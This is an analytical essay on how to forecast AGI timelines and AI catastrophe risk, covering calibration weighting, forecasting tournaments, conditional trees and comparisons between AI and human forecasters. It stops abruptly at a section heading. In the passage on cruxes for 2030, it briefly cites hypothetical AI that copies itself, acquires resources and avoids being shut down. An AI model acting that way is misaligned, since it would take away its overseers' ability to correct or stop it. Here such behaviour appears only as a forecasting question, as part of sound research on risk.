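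Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions about AI progress, with equally narrow ranges. Ana's four intervals contain 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true answers, which is close to ideal. Ben's contain 0, 5, 9 and 6, so AI progress exceeded his 95th percentile six times when it should have done so about once. Ana's calibration score is 0.83 and Ben's is 0.0014, which gives Ana about 600 times Ben's weight and makes a weighted average of their forecasts nearly the same as Ana's.

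Using this for AGI requires test questions that resemble the arrival of AGI, and none has resolved. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters do have a growing supply of short-range questions, such as what benchmark scores will be next year. LEAP includes many of these, and Murphy and colleagues plan to study whether the people who do best on them have different long-range views from other forecasters.

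Such questions are a weaker test than their number suggests. Cooke's formula assumes that the test questions are independent, but a single breakthrough can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. Ben's six misses may be one mistake counted six times. If the 20 questions contain only as much information as five independent ones, the scores become 0.97 and 0.27, and Ana gets less than four times Ben's weight. Ben may also have been wrong about the next year for reasons that have little to do with the next twenty years. An expert can predict next year's benchmark scores very well by extending the current trend, without knowing when that trend will change.

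The method is better suited to forecasting the inputs to a forecast than the date itself. Cotra's largest error was in predicting how quickly training methods would become more efficient, which researchers can measure within a year or two. A panel could forecast several such inputs, with each expert weighted by the accuracy of their earlier forecasts, and a model could then convert the results into a date. The model might still be wrong, but its inputs would come from people with a record of getting such numbers right.

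## A tournament in which months of argument left the gap open

Cooke's method decides how much each expert's opinion should count but doesn't try to change it. In 2022, before it set up LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to change people's opinions by paying experts and superforecasters to argue with each other for four months. Few of them changed their minds. A more intensive study the next year brought the two sides little closer, although they learned more about where they disagreed.

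### Four months of paid argument

From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast AI progress, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. They first forecast alone, then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read what another mixed team had written.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so for forecasts about years after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar describes. Besides giving their own forecasts, forecasters predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored better the closer they came. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash prizes. There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make accurate short-range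 forecasts. But superforecasters beat experts at it only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, called for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000. On those terms, 169 people would have worked at least 6,000 to 8,000 hours in total, or three to four years full-time, and received between $340,000 and $1.7 million. The institute's staff also spent about six months defining the questions and wrote an 800-page report, according to its research director, Ezra Karger, in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

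At the start, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger gives even this change little weight, because news about AI safety at the time may have caused it.

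The superforecasters moved closer to one another on timelines, while the AI experts moved further apart. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the spread of median dates for "advanced AI", a single system that must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to catch it out. The spread fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. The superforecasters finished with a median of 2060 and the AI experts with 2046. The forecasters also predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The spread on that question fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among AI experts, but only five AI experts answered, so one person could have caused most of the increase.

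Changing the question changed forecasts more than months of argument did. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. AGI was defined there as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as deeply. Superforecasters had earlier given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050 and a 75% chance that he would by 2100, which implies roughly 40% by 2070.

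The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then showed them the probabilities of some rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. Some people may have just wanted to give a very low number, since several chose the lowest figure that remained when the institute removed the rarest events from the list. AI experts would probably have changed their estimates less, because most had thought about the subject before, but Karger hadn't tested this by the time of the interview.

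### Why few people moved

Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalls that some experts based their forecasts on the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, superforecasters replied that these were one philosopher's opinions and not evidence, and neither side got any further. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a participant recalled that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the details of the question had faded from memory. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may not have been typical.

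Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when decades will pass before anyone can prove them wrong. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is good evidence of bias, but the pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people should expect the next few years to be fairly ordinary.

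### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with fewer people, who disagreed more strongly and talked more directly. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes two groups of 11. The worried group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (which funded the study) and by other effective altruists. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks both groups read background material and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

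The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

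Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. Nobody has tried that, but the sceptics spent more than twice as long as the worried group and changed their forecasts by 0.02 percentage points, so longer argument doesn't look promising.

Scientists who work with their opponents seem to make somewhat more progress. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars said they or their opponent had shifted their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant said the joint studies had shown when each side's intuition holds. Scientists can often run a new experiment together, whereas people who disagree about 2100 can mostly only exchange arguments both sides already know.

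### What waiting until 2030 would settle

The participants also looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expects the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

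The sceptics' forecasts explain why the gap would narrow so little. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to about 1%, still far below the worried group's. If METR finds nothing of the kind, the sceptics will hardly change their estimate, and the worried group will lower theirs somewhat.

A crux can close much more of the gap when two people agree on what each answer would mean. Suppose both give a 30% chance of catastrophe if AI learns to avoid shutdown by 2030 and a 1% chance if it doesn't, but one thinks AI is 80% likely to learn this and the other thinks it is 5% likely. Their overall forecasts of catastrophe start at about 24% and 2%, and in 2030 the two will agree completely. The institute suggests that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to have such a crux, because if they had one they would already disagree less.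 I don't think that follows, since the two people in this example disagree a lot until the answer arrives. But the sceptics and the worried group would draw very different conclusions from the same event, so waiting for it won't bring their forecasts together. Several cruxes might together close more of the gap than one, but the institute didn't ask how the answers to different cruxes were related, so nobody can calculate their combined effect.

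The participants did learn where they disagreed. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90% and the median worried participant at 88%, though they could still have expected it decades apart within the century. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens. The worried group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were close again on the chance of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing, with medians of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

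So a better estimate of when AI will match people at cognitive work would not settle most of this dispute. People constantly argue about progress on many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, but these were weak cruxes. The worried group's strongest cruxes tended to concern alignment, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Research that answered one group's questions would often fail to persuade the other. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether people they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, which is a reason to keep surveying the same people, as LEAP does.

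Closing the gap might not have changed many decisions. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. In the 2022 tournament, both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, and the largest share of 100 extra researchers. For choices like these, learning more about the size of the risk is almost useless. But these are small commitments, and someone deciding whether to halt AI development for ten years could easily choose differently if the risk were 20% rather than 0.1%.

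### How the forecasts scored

By September 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
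| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Across all the resolved questions, though, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

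The experts' better record on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress. They were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. The median expert expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

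Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the trend. On these questions, then, four months of work produced no clear gain over a method anyone can apply in a few minutes. However, many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple methods do well on those.

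### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A different group did better on AI benchmarks. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project scored the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most of these people had heard about the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, so they followed AI closely.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
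| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world than on most benchmarks. They expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. If so, collecting that data might improve forecasts more than recruiting better forecasters.

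The survey also found that people who expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone can have a long timeline because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because they think high scores don't bring AI much closer to replacing human workers. Ege Erdil has long timelines for the second reason, so fast progress on benchmarks is little evidence that he is wrong.

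Superforecasters and the general public did worst in Todd's October 2026 comparison. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers also made some very large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

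Company leaders did best, though they were slightly optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. They know what their companies are about to release, so they should do well at forecasts this short. They also have a financial interest in predicting fast progress, and anyone with that interest will look like a good forecaster when AI moves faster than most people expect. A period of slow progress would test their judgment better. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

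Todd's forecasts improved with practice. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had assumed that progress would slow partway back to its pre-2024 pace. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although the two are about equally large on the curve that benchmark scores usually follow. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate. That is a good reason to practice short-range forecasting, whether or not it helps with long-range questions.

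However, forecasting well one year does not guarantee forecasting well the next. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters for 2025, but her January 2026 forecast of that year's longest time horizon proved far too low within a few months.

### Whether one good year earns trust about 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the tournament between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris the year before that this might happen, because people who disagreed about the risks had made surprisingly similar short-range forecasts. An exponential curve looks much like a flat line near its beginning, so people who expect very different long-run outcomes can still agree about the near term. If one person gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens, an observer who trusted them equally should shift only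 to about 55–45 in favor of the first.

On AI progress, the experts and superforecasters did differ enough for the results to help show which group to trust. If each group counts as one forecaster and the four AI questions are independent, an observer who trusted both groups equally beforehand should now trust the experts about 65 times as much. But all four results reflect the same advances in language models, so they aren't independent. If together they carry only as much information as one typical question, the ratio is just under three.

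Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom will affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 46%. A funder might have weighted the two groups equally, for an average of 33%. Giving the experts three times as much weight as the superforecasters raises the average to about 40%, and giving them 65 times as much raises it to nearly 46%. Both adjustments assume that the group that understood 2025 better has an equally large advantage on 2050.

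There is little evidence on whether that assumption holds. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, and few gave probabilities. He also usually had no simple method to compare them with, so he couldn't tell how difficult the questions had been.

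Philip Tetlock, who co-founded the institute and whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, had kept better records. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), he and his colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell more steeply for border changes the further ahead people were forecasting.

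This is some reason to trust people with a good short-range record in the same subject. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. Most countries had the same borders and nuclear status after 25 years, and few people expect AI to change so little.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will test forecasts made about eight years ahead. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. After a no, someone who had trusted both groups equally would still have almost no reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2050.

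## Choosing which questions to forecast

The tournament's questions did little to show whose view of the long run to trust. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for better questions at the Forecasting Research Institute from May 2022 to October 2023. The researchers asked experts which events would change their minds about AI risk, then had forecasters estimate by how much. Among questions resolving by 2030, a very small group judged the new ones to be, on average, nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms.

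They wanted to predict whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Someone could substitute "AGI by 2040" and use the same interviews and formula. The ratings wouldn't carry over, because fast growth in AI revenue might be strong evidence that AGI is near but weak evidence about whether people will survive it.

### From an interview to a shortlist

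A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from a forecast and branches depending on whether some earlier event happens, with a revised forecast at the end of each branch. McCaslin and colleagues built trees in hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewer asked for the chance of extinction, then for events that would raise that chance a lot if they happened by a given date, often 2030. The interviewee had to consider each event at least 10% likely, a rule meant to keep out far-fetched disasters. The interviewee then picked the best event, said what their extinction forecast would become if it happened, and usually repeated the exercise for later dates. Each person whose interview produced one of the best questions would get $1,000.

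Most of these events were too vague to score, so the institute's staff rewrote them. One expert had proposed the arrival of an advanced AI that plans and is strategically aware, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines such a system. In the rewritten question, forecasters had to predict whether Carlsmith would be at least 90% confident by 2030 that such an AI exists. The interviews produced 75 questions, though the staff never finished wording some of the ones they didn't use.

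Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions, which helped the researchers choose a shortlist. They were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each question that remained. They gave the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. They rated 13 of the interview questions this way, along with ten that had drawn many forecasters on Metaculus or Manifold, another forecasting site. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each rated a few of the same questions.

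### A score for changing a forecast

Write $U$ for extinction by 2100 and $c$ for the event in the question. Once a forecaster has given $P(U)$, $P(c)$ and $P(U\mid c)$, the forecast for the case where the event doesn't happen follows:

$$P(U\mid\neg c)=\frac{P(U)-P(c)\,P(U\mid c)}{1-P(c)}$$

McCaslin and colleagues measure how far a forecast moves, from $p$ to $q$, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

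$$D(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

It is zero if the forecast stays put. Their value-of-information score averages it over the two possible answers:

$$\text{VOI}=P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)+P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U\mid\neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

Someone who is already nearly certain can't score any question highly, so the researchers divide by the score of an imaginary question whose answer would reveal $U$ itself:

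$$\text{Percentage of maximum}=\frac{\text{VOI}}{-P(U)\ln P(U)-P(\neg U)\ln P(\neg U)}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 0.1% chance and considers two events. The first is a made-up event that is likely to happen. The second is unlikely, and is based on a superforecaster's actual answers about whether AI systems would shut many people out of voting, banking, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030.

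| | Likely event | Very unlikely event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 50% | 0.5% |
| Chance of extinction if it does | 0.15% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction if it doesn't | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Percentage of maximum | 1.7% | 25% |

The unlikely event scores fifteen times as high because it accounts for half of this forecaster's total risk estimate (0.5% of 10% is 0.05%). If it were a thousand times less likely but still raised the forecast to 10%, it would score only 0.02%. So a rare event can make an excellent question by this measure, and the interviewers' 10% rule may have excluded some good questions. But this forecaster is 99.5% sure that the answer will be no. That answer would lower their forecast from 0.1% to 0.05%, which would change few plans.

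### Moving a belief and improving a decision

This definition of value is narrower than Raiffa and Schlaifer's, which depends on what a planner can do and how good each plan's results would be. The two agree for someone who decides only which probability to announce and whose only reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, which is true of some forecasters but hardly any funders.

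For the funder who thought short and long timelines equally likely, the study that was right 60% of the time scores 2.9% of the maximum, whatever the funder's options are. But the study was worth nothing to the funder when the robust plan was available, and 8 units when it wasn't.

The less valuable question can even have the higher score. The hypothetical $1 billion project is worth funding if the chance of AGI within ten years is above 25%. Suppose a funder puts that chance at 60% and expects an answer to move the estimate to 40% or 80%, with equal probability. The question scores 13% but is worth nothing, because the funder will pay for the project either way. If the funder instead starts at 24% and is equally likely to move to 22% or 26%, the question scores only 0.2% but is worth $20 million, because the funder would pay for the project at 26%.

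A question's usefulness also depends on when it will be resolved. The worried experts gave questions about 2050 to 2070 an average of 5.9% of the maximum, against 0.63% for questions about 2030. This makes sense because later events are closer to the outcome, but a funder who must commit money in 2028 can't use an answer that arrives in 2070. The problem is worse for AGI timelines. The question "Will AI match humans by 2040?" would score close to 100% for forecasting AGI by 2040, because the two are nearly the same question, but it would give no early warning.

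The links in a tree also don't have to be causal. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but adjusting the barometer won't prevent rain. A regulator who learned that an event is associated with higher risk would still need to know whether preventing the event lowers the risk. I'd use the score to shorten the list of questions, then ask which plan the answer to each remaining question would change, and when.

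### What the forecasters found informative

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten platform questions. For questions resolving by 2030, the ninefold average advantage was statistically significant (p = .025). The advantage was elevenfold for later questions, but that could more easily have been chance (p = .10). These are the average percentages of the maximum for some of the questions:

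| Question | Source | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't help | Interviews | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, travel and so on | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
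| OpenAI says by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% | not asked |
| Machines reach parity with humans before 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The ninefold figure is sensitive to one person's answer. The superforecaster in the worked example accounts for almost all of the 3.55% in the second row. Without that answer, the question would score about 0.5% and the average advantage would fall to roughly sixfold. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because one unusual opinion among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. That's reasonable, but it makes the ranking of individual questions almost meaningless, and none of the differences between the questions was statistically significant.

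It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the interviews. The researchers chose most of the 13 questions for the careful round because those questions had done well with someone in the quick round, but they chose the platform questions for popularity. As a check, they included two questions picked at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. These averaged 0.14%, hardly more than the platform questions' 0.12%. So the sifting may have mattered as much as the interviews, and someone could sift the hundreds of AI questions already on the platforms with much less effort than interviewing takes.

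### Why an important event can be a poor indicator

The superforecasters rated parity between humans and machines close to the bottom of the questions, although it would be one of the largest events in history. On average they thought it 53% likely before 2040 but said it would not change their forecast of extinction. All eight had taken part in the institute's adversarial collaboration as sceptics, and they saw early parity as evidence about timing rather than danger. The four worried experts who rated the question thought parity would make extinction 1.4 times as likely.

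An event can also be too predictable to be informative. If a forecaster is 95% sure that something will happen, seeing it happen can raise their forecast of extinction by at most about a twentieth of its current value, because the forecast already allows for it. The forecast could change much only if the event didn't happen, which the forecaster thinks has a 5% chance.

Sometimes the same answer to a question can mean two different things. If no aligned AGI exists by 2070, either people built AGI and failed to align it or they never built it. The worried experts seem to have had the first possibility in mind, since on average they thought this outcome would make extinction 1.5 times as likely. The superforecasters thought it would make extinction 0.8 times as likely, and the researchers suspect that they were imagining a world without AGI. A question about timelines can have the same flaw.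 A sharp fall in spending on AI chips might mean that progress has stalled or that someone has found a way to use fewer chips.

Platforms attract forecasters with questions that are interesting in themselves, so it isn't surprising that few of the popular ones are good indicators. McCaslin and colleagues thought that only one of the five top questions on Metaculus in July 2024 was interesting mainly for what it would indicate about something else. It was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

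### How steady the ratings were

Every superforecaster who answered in the one-minute round gave the revenue question a score of zero, but in the careful round it ranked second among the questions about 2030. Even the careful forecasts changed over time. Between July 2023 and the following spring, one superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, another's from 1% to 4.2%, and the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%. They may have been responding to the news, or the increase may have come from a harder exercise in which they forecast all 16 combinations of four events.

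Many participants found conditional forecasts difficult. Their first answers often implied that extinction together with some earlier event was more likely than extinction itself, which is impossible, and the survey software prompted them to revise. The eight superforecasters were all sceptical about AI risk and the 11 experts were all worried, so the study can't show whether the groups differ because of their training or their prior beliefs. The scores measure only how much people expect to learn. When the first questions resolve in 2030, somebody can ask the same people whether their forecasts changed as they had predicted.

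This process took a lot of work. A team of eight wrote the questions, and carefully rating all 75 would have taken each forecaster 25 hours, at 20 minutes per question. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to give probabilities afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full process only for very important subjects with large research budgets, and suggest writing just one or two questions per interview.

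### What AI forecasters make cheaper

AI can now do much of the rating. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Rating 75 questions takes two forecasts for each question and one for extinction itself, so at $5 each, the 151 forecasts would cost $755. Building a good forecaster isn't expensive either. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, and the developer of the winning system had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

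Cheap AI forecasts are also accurate, at least over a few months. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test of AI forecasters, compares them with superforecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported early in 2026 that the humans still led, and the institute projected that AI would catch up in November. But in a survey the institute published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

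That human score comes from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, complains in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are normally a large part of their work. The institute planned a new human round for the autumn.

A more important objection for conditional trees is that a good score on ForecastBench is weaker evidence of skill on newly written questions, such as one about AI in 2035, which have no forecast from a prediction platform to start from. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from such platforms, and forecasters see the platform's own recent forecast before giving theirs. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzed 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying that forecast, and that none did demonstrably better after a correction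 for the number of comparisons. The institute also runs simple models of its own with and without the platform's forecast. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and copying would have scored about 71. These models lack the search tools of the best systems, so the result understates what AI can do without that forecast.

Metaculus uses fresh human forecasts each season. Its *FutureEval* page describes a synthesis of 11 analyses, published in May 2026, in which its professional forecasters had beaten the bots in every comparison up to then. The gap has since nearly closed. In the newest results, published on December 1 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a team of ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, compared with 20 points in the spring of 2025. A difference that small could easily be due to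 chance (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The result also depends heavily on which bots are included, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

For short-range questions, then, a funder can replace a panel of superforecasters with a few good AI systems and lose little or no accuracy. It could rate thousands of candidate questions instead of 75, or repeat the ratings every month. But if the scores are as noisy as those in the conditional trees study, the questions at the top of a very long list will mostly be there because of errors in their favour, so the funder should rate them again with different systems before relying on them.

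### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

A conditional tree depends mainly on conditional forecasts, which the tournaments don't test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that when the institute tried AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed there thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and expected a proper measurement in a few months.

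Scoring these forecasts is difficult because only one branch of the tree ever happens. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then see how often each outcome follows and whether the change caused it. The results should show whether an AI understands conditional and causal questions, but not whether its forecasts about AGI are right.

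AI might also help with the causal problem in real forecasts by considering many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations, which no human panel would forecast. Astral Codex Ten expects AI to do this for slightly more money. Two forecasts for each combination, at $5 each, would cost about $10,000, or less if the system could reuse its research. A large funder could afford that, but nobody has published a study of how well this approach works.

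Forecasts about AI itself are particularly weak. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this. The institute's experts say the forecaster just raises every estimate about AI without working out what would follow from fast progress, which a conditional tree for AGI requires. Averaging several systems won't help much either, because many of them use the same few underlying models and probably make the same mistake.

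Distant forecasts are cheap to produce, but nobody can check them yet. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system took five minutes to give a 7% chance that American respiratory infections will halve by 2040. It listed sensible reasons that a reader can check, such as the number of viruses and the cost of cleaning indoor air, but nobody can check the 7% itself until 2040, and even then one outcome would be little evidence of whether it was right. The funder may have to use the money it saves on producing the forecast to pay people to examine the reasoning.

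Some of the work that comes before forecasting is also hard to hand over to an AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a co-founder of Mantic, another forecasting company, who says that the most advanced models can write their own questions. Those questions may be good, but an AI that learns from public text may miss ideas that experts haven't written down. When a member of McCaslin's team compared 31 ideas about alignment from the expert interviews with the questions already on forecasting platforms, only two were fully or mostly covered and five were entirely new. The funder also still has to list the plans it is choosing between and work out what credence would make it switch. Without those, any forecaster can only look for questions that change beliefs, whether or not they would change the decision.

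## A timeline model revised four times in a year

A funder can follow a public model that someone else updates instead of commissioning its own forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which includes Daniel Kokotajlo, first published such a model in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland updated the model that June. The group replaced it at the end of December and revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, making four revisions in under a year, including the replacement.

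The group has changed its main milestone twice, so its headline dates can't all go in one series. In 2025 it forecast a "superhuman coder", which could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. From December 2025 to August 2026 it forecast the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. In November it switched to the Superhuman AI Researcher. These are the medians for the Automated Coder:

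| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model, with smaller speed-ups from AI before it fully automates coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods using coding speed-ups and revenue |

A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, joined in August with a 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030.

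The December revision changed the model's output more than its makers' beliefs. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reported a delay to the "doom timeline" and quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030". But Kokotajlo also said that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published its scenario. The old model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

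### Extending a curve

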